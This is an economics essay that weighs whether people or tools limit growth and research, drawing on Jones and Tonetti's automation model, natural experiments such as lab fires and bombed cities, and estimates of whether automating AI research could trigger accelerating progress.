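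Here m is what one machine produces at that task and p is what one worker produces. Both vary across tasks and over time. A third kind of productivity, z, multiplies the combined output of all tasks and covers everything else, such as better products or less waste.

Inventions enter the model as new ways to do old tasks. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, but "till the soil" stays on the model's list of tasks.

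A firm automates a task when a machine can do it at least as cheaply as a person. Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour and packs 20 boxes an hour, which comes to $1 a box. A machine that costs $90 an hour and packs 60 boxes is too expensive, at $1.50 a box. Once engineers improve it to pack 90, it also costs $1 a box, and the firm switches.

If a machine replaces a worker when each can pack a box for $1, the switch saves nothing at first. But if the machine's productivity then grows by 4 percent a year and the worker's would have grown by 0.5 percent, after 20 years the machine packs a box for 46 cents, while the worker would cost 91 cents (with wages and machine costs unchanged). So the gain from automation comes from giving a task to something that improves faster.

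How much growth comes from automation therefore depends on how long we keep counting the gains after a task switches from people to machines. If we count only the moment of switching, the answer is zero. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. Apple added almost nothing in its first year and a great deal since, so the answer depends on how long Apple counts as new.

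### How fast machines and people improved

Since switching adds nothing by itself, TFP growth in the model has two parts:

TFP growth = (growth of p + growth of z) + capital share × (growth of m − growth of p)

The growth rates of m and p are averages over the tasks that machines and people do. The first part is what the economy would gain if machines improved no faster than people. The second is the extra gain from machines' faster improvement, weighted by capital's share of income.

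In official statistics, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, capital's share of income averaged 35 percent, and labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. Some of that labour productivity growth occurred because automation concentrated workers on fewer tasks, without anyone getting better at them. If automation leaves 100 workers with 50 tasks instead of 100, each remaining task gets twice as much labour, and output per worker rises.

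This effect equals x / (1 − σ), where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7 and σ at 0.3, which gives 2.4 points. Subtracting that from 2.3 leaves about −0.1 points for people and everything else together. Machines must then have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people, because −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 is roughly 1.2.

The calculation assumes that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the human tasks that remain. If that is right, people and everything else contributed at most −0.1, and machines' lead is at least 3.6. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. People need a lot of time for complicated sums, which machines could do early on, but hardly any effort to walk or recognise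 a face. Jones and Tonetti add that future research could test the assumption directly.

The result for people leaves out two ways in which they have improved. Official TFP figures already count better education as additional labour, and whatever people achieve with a computer counts as the computer's productivity at that task. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduate would be than a 1950 graduate at inverting matrices or writing essays *without* a computer, and answer "probably not much".

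The economist Alwyn Young found that, in conventional accounts, the productivity of US capital appears to fall, by 1 percent a year in private business. The task model also explains this strange pattern. In the model, firms spread their machines over more and more tasks, so each task has less capital even though the machines keep improving.

### An AI tool supplied the key number

No official statistic records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks for an industry, all of which people could in principle do. It then estimated what fraction of each task machines did at various dates, and Jones and Tonetti averaged these fractions to get the share. For private business, the estimated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent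 in 2023.

Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat the queries many times to find the margin of error. If machines took over tasks at only half the estimated rate, their lead over people in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and nearly all TFP growth would come from people and other sources. Half the rate would also mean that machines did about 64 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 percent, and it isn't obvious that people or machines can tell those two figures apart. The result also depends on how finely the list divides each kind of work. A list with a dozen kinds of welding and one entry for management will show more automation than a list with the reverse.

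### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines took over no more tasks after 1950, but that machines, people and everything else still improved as fast as they actually did. In this scenario, at least 87 percent of TFP growth in private business up to 2023 would have disappeared.

If machines had kept improving but had only ever done the same third of tasks, those tasks would have become cheap and made up a smaller share of costs, so further improvements would have mattered less. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, when it was actually 42 percent.

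| Sector | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead over people (minimum, points per year) | TFP growth lost without further automation (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade, from 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
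| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

The contributions of automation and better machines to growth overlap, because firms would have had little reason to automate without better machines. The 87 percent therefore doesn't imply that better machines contributed only the other 13 percent. The thought experiment also assumes that engineers would have kept improving machines just as quickly with fewer uses for them, which Jones and Tonetti admit may not be true.

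These figures come from a March 2026 draft and differ a lot from earlier ones. The January slides for Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) used the same estimate of x but set σ to 0.5.

| Result for private business | January 2026 (σ = 0.5) | March 2026 (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | 134% | 87% |
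| Extra income in 2060 if past patterns continue | 19% | 13% |

A loss of 134 percent means TFP would have fallen. In February, between the two drafts, Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future* summarised a talk in which automation accounted for "around half" of past growth.

Jones and Tonetti published another version in November 2026 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, and σ seems to have changed again. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports from the paper that if machines suddenly became a tenth as productive at tasks worth 1 percent of GDP, output would fall by 68 percent. The task formula gives 68 percent when σ is 0.2 and 39 percent when σ is 0.3. At 0.2, the March draft's robustness checks imply a lead for machines of between 2.2 and 3.6 points and a loss of between 57 and 87 percent. These changes affect the size of the result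 more than its direction.

### Unlimited software

The same model shows how little a huge improvement in one kind of machine may add. If software became infinitely productive tomorrow and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is software's share of GDP, about 2 percent. With σ at 0.5, the United States would be about 2 percent richer. With σ at 0.3, it would be only 0.9 percent richer.

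In the March draft, unlimited machine thinking would add 18 percent to output if cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. It would add 50 percent with σ at 0.5 and more than triple output with σ at 0.75. These calculations also hold invention fixed, so they are of little use in judging the human-centred camp's main hope, that machine thinkers would discover new things.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that σ is below 1. First, Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They regard these as upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms in the data could also respond by automating. Second, when σ is below 1, the price of an input that becomes abundant falls faster than its quantity grows, so its share of income shrinks. The income that businesses earn from computers fits this pattern.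 It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of private-business output in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3 percent, although computing power has increased enormously. These statistics date from December 2024, so they can't show whether spending on AI has reversed the decline.

Neely also reports that a tenfold improvement in tasks worth 1 percent of GDP would raise output by less than 1 percent, while a tenfold deterioration would cut it by two thirds. As a real example, Neely describes a newly installed router in Arkansas that flooded the US aviation network with data and halted flights nationwide. This doesn't imply that better routers would make air travel faster. Similarly, making the engines of 1950 much worse might have reduced output far more than making them much better would have raised it.

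### Machines as the driver, people as the bottleneck

In Jones and Tonetti's account, machines drive growth and slowly improving human labour is the bottleneck. Vinding is then right that growth came mostly from better tools, and the human-centred camp is right that people are the scarce input. This makes the computer puzzle much less puzzling, because computers could improve a millionfold and output could still be limited by the people who do everything else.

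Radiology is a small-scale example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. As Jones points out, there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. They do much more than read scans, and a machine that helps with one part of the job can make the rest more valuable.

But each camp's claim holds only in a qualified form. The bottleneck here is human labour, not just human thinking. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades such tasks as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a dementia patient through a confused night. These require judgement, but also hands and physical presence. This account therefore supports the view that people hold back the economy more than the view that thinking alone does.

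The tool-centred camp objects that the model contains only capital and labour, and that firms in it can always accumulate more capital. Energy, ores and laboratory instruments aren't separate inputs that might run short, so the accounting could not have identified any of them as the bottleneck. It shows that people were scarcer than machines in general, but not whether some particular kind of tool was scarcer still.

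### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. Society spends a constant share of its output on research, and new ideas improve machines a lot and people slightly. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

In one simulation, machines across the economy keep their historical lead of 3.6 points a year. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be with constant growth. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. In a somewhat faster version in Jones's slides of May 2026, growth reaches 13 percent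 by 2040.

The fast simulation starts in 2020, but US economic growth since then has been well below 4 to 6 percent a year. The simulation's dates therefore make sense only if they follow from a change that hasn't yet shown up in the statistics.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how much of each gain in output returns through research. Jones and Tonetti call this number Φ (capital phi). If output grows by 1 percent, the research it pays for eventually raises income per person by Φ percent. Like the return to research, it has a threshold at 1. Φ is about 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one, where people do an ever smaller share of tasks but never quite none. Long-run growth per person in the slow simulation is then

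Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent, the answer is 19 percent a year, though the economy needs a very long time to get there. If Φ were 0.90, it would be 9 percent. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero, so the number of people still matters in an economy where machines do almost everything.

In the January draft, with σ at 0.5, Φ for private business was 1.40 and growth exploded. Changing that one parameter between drafts replaced an eventual explosion with very fast but finite growth, but moved the forecast for 2060 by only a few percent. In the March version of the slow simulation, the economy follows practically the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over all tasks or people keep 3 percent of them forever, so growth statistics from those years could not be used to tell which future was coming. Growth later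 explodes in the first case and falls to about 0.5 percent a year in the second.

Other economists expect something between the two simulations. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are very optimistic about AI's future capabilities but think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies.

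### What critics say is missing

Coey thinks Jones and Tonetti's method is sensible for measuring past automation, but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. One objection is that ideas in the model improve machines at every task by the same percentage, whereas real firms would direct their research at whatever was holding them back, because that would be most profitable. This objection has some merit, but firms have had the same incentive since 1950, so the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already includes their efforts to automate expensive work. Targeted research would raise that rate only if AI made the remaining tasks easier to target than they used to be.

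Coey also suggests relieving the shortage of people directly by adding "digital workers", AI systems that do the work of employees and that firms can multiply by investing in them. But machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task, and firms can already buy more of them. Digital workers would make a large difference only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or if firms could multiply them much faster than ordinary equipment. So the disagreement is about how soon machines can do the last human tasks. The past rate of automation is a poor guide to that if AI systems can transfer what they learn from one task to many others. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading gradually more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles.

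A third criticism is that the model draws too sharp a line between machine tasks and human tasks. Coey points out that people often use AI as a partner, so better machines may also make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks. A nurse with a better monitor, for example, can look after more patients without being replaced. If such cases are common, the bottleneck will limit future growth less than the model implies. It would also be harder to divide past gains between machines and people, because some of the gains would belong to both.

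Coey's remaining objections are about research. AI may change the exponents λ and φ by helping scientists search old work and choose better experiments, but Jones and Tonetti keep φ at −2 throughout. Their model also has no separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI, which would depend on what happens inside AI laboratories. Neither omission affects the accounting of the past, but both could make growth in the simulations too slow.

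### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to check whether explosive growth is approaching before growth itself takes off. Computing keeps getting cheaper. If it can easily replace other inputs (σ above 1), firms should increase their use of it enough that its share of income rises despite the falling price. Capital's total share of income should also rise, and productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. Consumers should spend a growing share of their money on information goods.

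Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but at rates that put any singularity many decades away.

More recent figures for three of these indicators point much the same way:

| Indicator | Sign of an approaching explosion | Recent US figures |
|---|---|---|
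| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100 percent | Rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023 |
| Computing's share of income | Rises | Fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent |
| Productivity growth | Keeps accelerating | 1.8 percent (annualised) at the end of 2025 |

If capital's share kept rising at its 2000 to 2023 pace, it would not reach 80 percent until around 2120. Frey adds that the productivity figure drops to 0.2 percent over the year once the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco removes the effect of working people and machines harder.

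Two of the three tests are therefore negative, and the positive one is ambiguous. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share can rise simply because machines take over more tasks, even when σ is well below 1. The capital-share test can also fail to detect explosive growth. In the version of their fast simulation where people keep a vanishing share of tasks, growth explodes while capital's share of income stays at about 37 percent.

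## Natural experiments in which people or tools changed alone

Under the equation for research effort, the human-centred and tool-centred models predict different results only when people and tools change by different proportions. For most of history the two grew together, but occasionally an outside event changes only one of them, as when a government dismisses professors but leaves their laboratories intact, or a fire destroys a laboratory but hurts no one.

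Economists call these events natural experiments. They are useful only if their cause is unrelated to how well the research was going. If a university closes its weakest laboratory and the staff then publish little, they might have published little anyway. Researchers also need a comparison group of similar people or places that the event did not affect, to estimate what would have happened without it.

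### Dismissed scholars and bombed departments

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing scholars and losing research facilities within the same university systems. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars, first in Germany and after 1938 in Austria. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed research facilities in both countries. Both losses varied widely between science departments, and the study uses these differences to estimate how much each loss reduced a department's scientific output. Departments that lost little serve as a guide to how the others might have developed. Neither loss should reflect a department's scientific prospects, because the Nazis selected scholars by ancestry and politics, and Allied bombers didn't choose targets by departments' research records.

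In the short run, losing 10 percent of its human capital to the dismissals lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10 percent of its physical capital to the bombing. If output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would drop to about the 42nd percentile after the loss of human capital and the 48th after the loss of physical capital. Only the damage from the dismissals persisted in the long run.

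The fourfold difference in the short run is better evidence about the bottleneck than the difference in persistence, because recovery depends largely on how easily a department can replace what it lost. In the equation for research effort, the fourfold difference implies a weight of about 0.8 on people if people and tools are both set to 1. But a tool-centred model with a weight of 0.1 on people gives the same difference if a department has 36 times as many tools per person. So people seem to have been the scarcer input in these departments, but either model could explain why.

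The fourfold difference may also be overstated. Waldinger found that losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others, because stars attract other successful scientists. Suppose the 10 percent is a share of the number of staff, and the dismissed scholars were on average twice as productive as the colleagues who stayed. The department would then have lost about 18 percent of its talent, and losing a given share of talent would have done only a little over twice as much damage as losing the same share of facilities. Bomb damage is also an imperfect measure of lost equipment, since staff can carry instruments out or borrow them from a neighbour.

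The departments probably lost more in the long run than science as a whole did. A department without its star may recruit weaker successors for decades, but the people it fails to attract usually work elsewhere. Many of the dismissed scholars also continued their research in Britain or the United States.

### Deaths of leading scientists

A scientist who dies can't continue working elsewhere. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 leading academics who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Their coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover. MIT News reported a range of 5 to 10 percent and put the number of coauthors at 8,220.

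Coauthors whose research topics overlapped most with the star's lost the most. Physical and social closeness mattered less. If the main loss had been access to the star's laboratory, colleagues in the same building should have suffered most, so the pattern suggests that the coauthors lost a source of ideas. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a laboratory can also send cell lines or mice to distant groups working on the same topic.

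A fall of 5 to 8 percent in the coauthors' output is modest, considering how eminent these scientists were. The coauthors had other collaborators. The figure understates the loss by leaving out what the star would have written alone or with new partners. But it also leaves out any work by outsiders who took up the star's topics afterwards, which could offset some of the loss.

In early European printing, newcomers did fill the gap when a firm's owner died. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar followed more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 European cities between 1454 and 1600. When an owner-manager died prematurely, the firm's output fell sharply, although its presses had presumably survived. But more new firms then entered the city's market and competition increased persistently, so the city could replace the owner much more easily than the firm could.

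### Equipment that nobody sells

The bombed departments Waldinger studied recovered, but individual scientists who lose their equipment often don't. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, collected data on 102 incidents that damaged laboratories between 1980 and 2012, including fires, floods, vandalism and technical failures. They excluded incidents that injured or killed scientists. They matched each of the 244 affected laboratory heads with a scientist at another institution who had a similar field, career and publication record, and followed both for up to 20 years.

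Compared with their matches, the affected scientists published 16 percent fewer papers, or 18 percent fewer when each paper is weighted by the impact of its journal. That amounts to about 0.6 papers a year, and the gap had not closed after 20 years. The number of papers in the top 5 percent by citations fell most, by about 28 percent, compared with 14 percent for those in the bottom half.

The table converts the study's estimates into percentages.

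| Laboratory heads | Change in impact-weighted publications |
|---|---|
| Same department, own laboratory undamaged | +8% (not statistically significant) |
| Damage below $100,000 | −8% (not statistically significant) |
| Damage of $100,000 to $1 million | −20% |
| Damage of $1 million to $10 million | −26% |
| Damage of $10 million or more | −21% (weaker evidence) |
| Lost only equipment and materials available from suppliers | −6% (not statistically significant) |
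| Lost some equipment or materials they had made themselves | −24% |

Scientists in the same department whose laboratories escaped did not publish less, so general disruption can't explain the result. Distress probably can't either, because laboratory heads published no fewer papers as first author, the usual place for whoever did most of the work. Their papers as last author, the usual place for whoever provided the laboratory, fell by 18 percent.

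The last two rows largely reconcile this study with Waldinger's. Scientists who lost only things they could buy published less for about two years and then caught up. Losing things nobody sells, such as home-made instruments, specially bred animals and collections of specimens, did the lasting damage. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Even if a scientist never recovers from such a loss, the department can recover by hiring someone new.

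A genetic strain counts as a tool here, so this result supports the tool-centred model. But the strain was scarce mainly because it had taken a scientist years of work to produce. In Baruffaldi and Gaessler's model, scientists divide their time between building specialised equipment and producing results with it. A scientist with 20 working years left who needs 14 to rebuild the equipment has six for producing results, and may do better to change topic. Human time therefore limits the supply of these tools, and the tools limit research. Machine researchers could ease the shortage of time, but the animals would still take just as long to breed.

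Heads of older laboratories recovered better, often after turning to new topics. Those with very old laboratories who lost only standard equipment even became more productive than their matches, probably because the replacements were more modern. If so, better tools made the same people more productive. But Baruffaldi and Gaessler warn that heads of older laboratories may also differ in seniority, resources and collaborators, any of which could have helped them recover.

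### Bombed cities

In the last months of the Second World War, American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 Japanese cities they targeted. In most of these cities the great majority of residents survived, though many had to leave. Other cities, including Kyoto, were almost undamaged and serve as a comparison group.

In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein (2004) examined 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries. They found that the typical bombed city regained its pre-war share of population and manufacturing, and even its particular pre-war industries. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that an earlier study by the same economists found that city populations returned to their pre-war trends within about two decades. The atomic bomb levelled the centre of Hiroshima and spared the outskirts,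 but the distribution of people and jobs within the city returned to its pre-war pattern within five years, according to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*.

This is weak evidence that buildings and machines matter little as long as people survive, because a city can regain its share of manufacturing while the whole country remains poorer than it would have been. If bombs had destroyed half the machines in every Japanese city, the shares would not have changed, however much output had fallen. Undamaged factories could also supply new machines during the recovery.

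At the scale of a city, people were replaceable too. The bomb may have killed more than a fifth of Hiroshima's residents, yet the city's population returned to its earlier trend. A city can draw new residents from the rest of the country more easily than a physics department can find another leading physicist. The recovery of bombed cities therefore can't show that people matter more than buildings.

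Cities did not recover equally well everywhere. In a study of Germany described by Broadstreet, the populations of West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, while East German cities followed a different path. Allied bombs had destroyed buildings in both, so the difference probably has more to do with what happened after the war than with the destruction itself.

### New tools for the same people

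New tools can also arrive where the population has hardly changed. Johannes Gutenberg developed his printing press in Mainz around 1450. *Information technology and economic change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that about 200 of more than 1,000 historic European cities had a press by 1500, and that these cities grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. Dittmar uses city growth to measure prosperity because direct income figures are scarce.

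The cities that adopted printing early had no advantage before it arrived, which is evidence against the idea that printers simply moved to the most promising cities. Dittmar also used a city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it would adopt the press. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, so a nearby city was more likely to get a press for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. This method works only if being close to Mainz didn't help a city grow in some other way.

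Early modern cities grew slowly, so growing 60 percent faster made only a small difference each year. A city that would otherwise have grown by 30 percent over the century would have grown by 48 percent, or about 0.4 percent a year instead of 0.3. Some of the additional residents probably came from other towns, so the benefit to Europe as a whole would have been smaller. Before this study, economists had found no macroeconomic evidence that printing had any effect.

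The printing press shows that a new tool can affect growth considerably without a prior increase in population. This may not count against the human-centred model, however. Books let people learn from many others they would never meet, so a supporter of the collective-brain thesis could say that the press raised growth by connecting more minds. A press also needed skilled printers, who had to arrive with the machine or learn the trade when it came.

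More recent studies look at tools that suddenly became cheaper for researchers. Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion-sensing camera, in 2010 for video games, so its arrival had little to do with the state of academic research on motion sensing. In that research, it replaced much more expensive equipment. Changes in licensing terms can also suddenly make existing genetically engineered mice cheaper to use. Baruffaldi and Gaessler cite studies in which the costs of engineered mice, motion sensors and gene-editing tools affected how research fields developed and who worked together. They also cite evidence that information technology raised research productivity, and that a large new research facility in Britain increased scientific output nearby.

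These results favour the tool-centred model, but a cheaper tool often changes who works in a field. If an inexpensive sensor attracts newcomers, the field gains researchers as well as equipment, and other fields may lose those researchers. A new facility may also attract scientists who would have published just as much elsewhere. A good test would follow the same people before and after the tool arrived and measure what happened to the fields they left.

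AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is harder to study in this way because researchers worldwide gained access at almost the same time. A study therefore has to compare research questions that depend heavily on protein shapes with similar questions that don't. Even then, an increase in protein research could partly reflect effort shifted from other topics. AlphaFold also does work that used to require both laboratory equipment and expert judgement, so supporters of either model could cite its success as evidence.

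### A loss in one place and a loss everywhere

In all these cases of destruction, the rest of the world still made the lost equipment or could make something similar. Suppose there are 10,000 electron microscopes in the world and manufacturers produce 500 a year. A fire that destroys one delays one laboratory by a few months. If all 10,000 vanished, replacing them would take 20 years, or longer if manufacturers need microscopes to make microscopes. Vinding's thought experiment about a world that loses its engines involves this second kind of loss, and no natural experiment comes close to it. The oil shock of the 1970s was a partial example, because importing countries couldn't turn to a cheaper supplier.

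Local losses of people have the same limitation. A department that loses a chemist can hire one from another university, but if all chemists disappeared, nobody would be left to train their successors. Local experiments therefore understate how much the world depends on both people and tools, and they can't show which of the two they understate more.

The changes are also too small to identify σ, which forecasts about AI depend on. Waldinger's fourfold difference implies a weight of 0.8 on people. With that weight, losing a tenth of the people lowers research effort by about 8 percent whether σ is 0.5 or 1. But a thousandfold increase in thinking would raise it about fivefold if σ is 0.5 and about 250-fold if σ is 1.

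### What is scarce in science and what is scarce elsewhere

For science in rich countries, these experiments support the human-centred view, with qualifications. People who know a field well are harder to replace than equipment that a supplier can deliver. In the departments Waldinger studied, losing people also did more immediate damage. Star scientists mattered much more than their numbers would suggest, which fits the version of the model that emphasises the quality of minds. The main exception is equipment that scientists have to make themselves, which can be almost as hard to replace as a colleague.

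A shortage of experts in science need not limit the whole economy. Science departments employ unusually specialised people and can buy most of their equipment from much larger industries. If physicists need twice as many lasers, the world's factories can probably make them easily. But if the whole economy needs twice as much electricity, it has to build the power stations itself, along with the mines and factories that supply their parts.

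Research is also only one step towards higher output. If a more efficient power station takes two years to design and eight to build, better researchers might halve the design time, but the first station would still take nine years instead of ten. Thinking could then be the scarce input in design, while construction equipment or skilled builders limited how fast the economy grew.

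## AI research as a present-day test

Most natural experiments take away people or equipment. In AI laboratories, by contrast, the amount of thinking that goes into research is growing very fast. The leading laboratories doubled or tripled their staff every year in the early 2020s, and the work done by machines has grown even faster. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

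Computing power plays two roles in AI research. Chips that run AI systems as programmers or researchers supply thinking, so they count towards H in the equation for research effort. Chips that test new ideas by training trial models count towards T, as laboratory equipment. This equipment is easier to measure than the tools of a whole economy, because its quantity is the number of calculations it can do. AI research also needs a lot of it. By one estimate, experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of models used the other 10 percent.

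If thinking is the main limit, AI systems that do research should greatly speed up AI research even without more chips for experiments. If tools are the main limit, the shortage of chips should soon hold these systems back.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ between researchers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese firm DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and they measured how strongly the firms shifted from researchers to computing power in response. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that the firms can easily substitute one for the other.

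They then measured computing power by how many experiments a firm could run at the scale of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero would make researchers and experiments near-perfect complements.

The result flips because computing became cheaper while a full-scale experiment became more expensive. The table shows how both can happen in an imaginary laboratory.

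| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 at $100,000 each | 200 at $150,000 each |
| Computing power | 100 units at $100,000 each | 9,000 units at $10,000 each |
| Units needed for a full-scale experiment | 10 | 1,000 |
| Full-scale experiments | 10 at $1 million each | 9 at $10 million each |
| Wages as a share of spending | 50% | 25% |

The price of a unit of computing fell by a factor of 15 relative to a salary, and the laboratory bought 45 times as many units per researcher, which implies a σ of about 1.4. The same staff and budget imply a σ of about 0.4 if we count full-scale experiments instead of units of computing, since an experiment became nearly seven times as expensive relative to a salary and the laboratory ran less than half as many per researcher.

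Which calculation is right depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider this an open question. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but small tests may reveal little about what works at the largest scales. Better researchers, human or machine, might also learn to get more out of small tests, substituting thinking for equipment.

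Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, so the regression that produced −0.10 can show only whether firms hired fewer people when researchers became expensive relative to computing. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 assumes that raw computing power is the right measure, but adding the size of the largest models to the regression changed σ, which shouldn't happen if that were true. This estimate also falls to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements, with a different method of calculating computing prices.

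The table shows the factor by which research effort grows if thinking increases but the computing power for experiments doesn't. It assumes that thinking has a weight of one third, roughly the share of model development costs that went to researchers' salaries according to an estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
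| 0.89 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | about 170 |

A thousandfold increase may be plausible. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers, one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, if the systems need about as much of it to run as today's do. Such companies now employ thousands. So the same four firms' records are consistent with anything from no gain to an enormous one.

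### Does each doubling of research pay for the next?

If experiments are not a bottleneck and machines do all the research, progress accelerates when the return to research is above one. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated this return from the history of three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals for two of the three subfields extend below one, in one case to 0.38.

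Software efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. Under the paper's central values, this progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

That calculation sets λ to 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double what they achieve. Most models assume that λ is at most 1. The table uses a λ of 1 and the same starting pace. The estimate for chess and the value of 1.07 come from a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

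| Return to research | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (computer chess) | 15% longer | never |
| 1.07 (that paper's own estimate) | 4% shorter | 7.6 years |
| 1.39 (average of the three subfields) | 18% shorter | 1.9 years |
| 1.89 (language models) | 28% shorter | 1.2 years |

A return only slightly above one would therefore leave years in which to notice the acceleration.

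The historical estimates may also attribute to researchers gains that came from their equipment. They cover years when computing power grew rapidly, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the return could be lower than estimated. Other errors could make the estimates too low. For example, most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including these would raise the return.

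*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds the condition that progress accelerates only if the returns for both capability and efficiency are above one. Capability is the share of research tasks that machines can do, and efficiency is how much work they do at those tasks per unit of computing. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress.

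The central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns were above one in 49 percent of simulations, a figure that depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and isn't a probability. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of simulations. If that is right, the number of machine researchers the available chips can run is a more likely obstacle than the range of tasks those researchers can do. That fits the version of the human-centred model that emphasises the number of minds. But this analysis leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it can't show whether tools would then become the bottleneck.

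### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask a more immediate question, which is how useful AI systems would have to be today for progress to keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. The threshold follows in three steps:

1. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about one.
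2. Software that is about 15 percent more efficient raises a model's score by one point.
3. With a return of one, keeping up the pace after a 15 percent gain in efficiency takes 15 percent more research effort.

A one-point gain therefore sustains the next one only if it makes research at least 15 percent more productive. In symbols, the condition is

1 × ε × 6.5 > 1

The 1 is the return to research, and ε is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The 6.5 measures how strongly the index responds to software efficiency, and dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15.

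Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, when evidence that AI made engineers faster was inconclusive. In 2026, Anthropic engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9 percent per point. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

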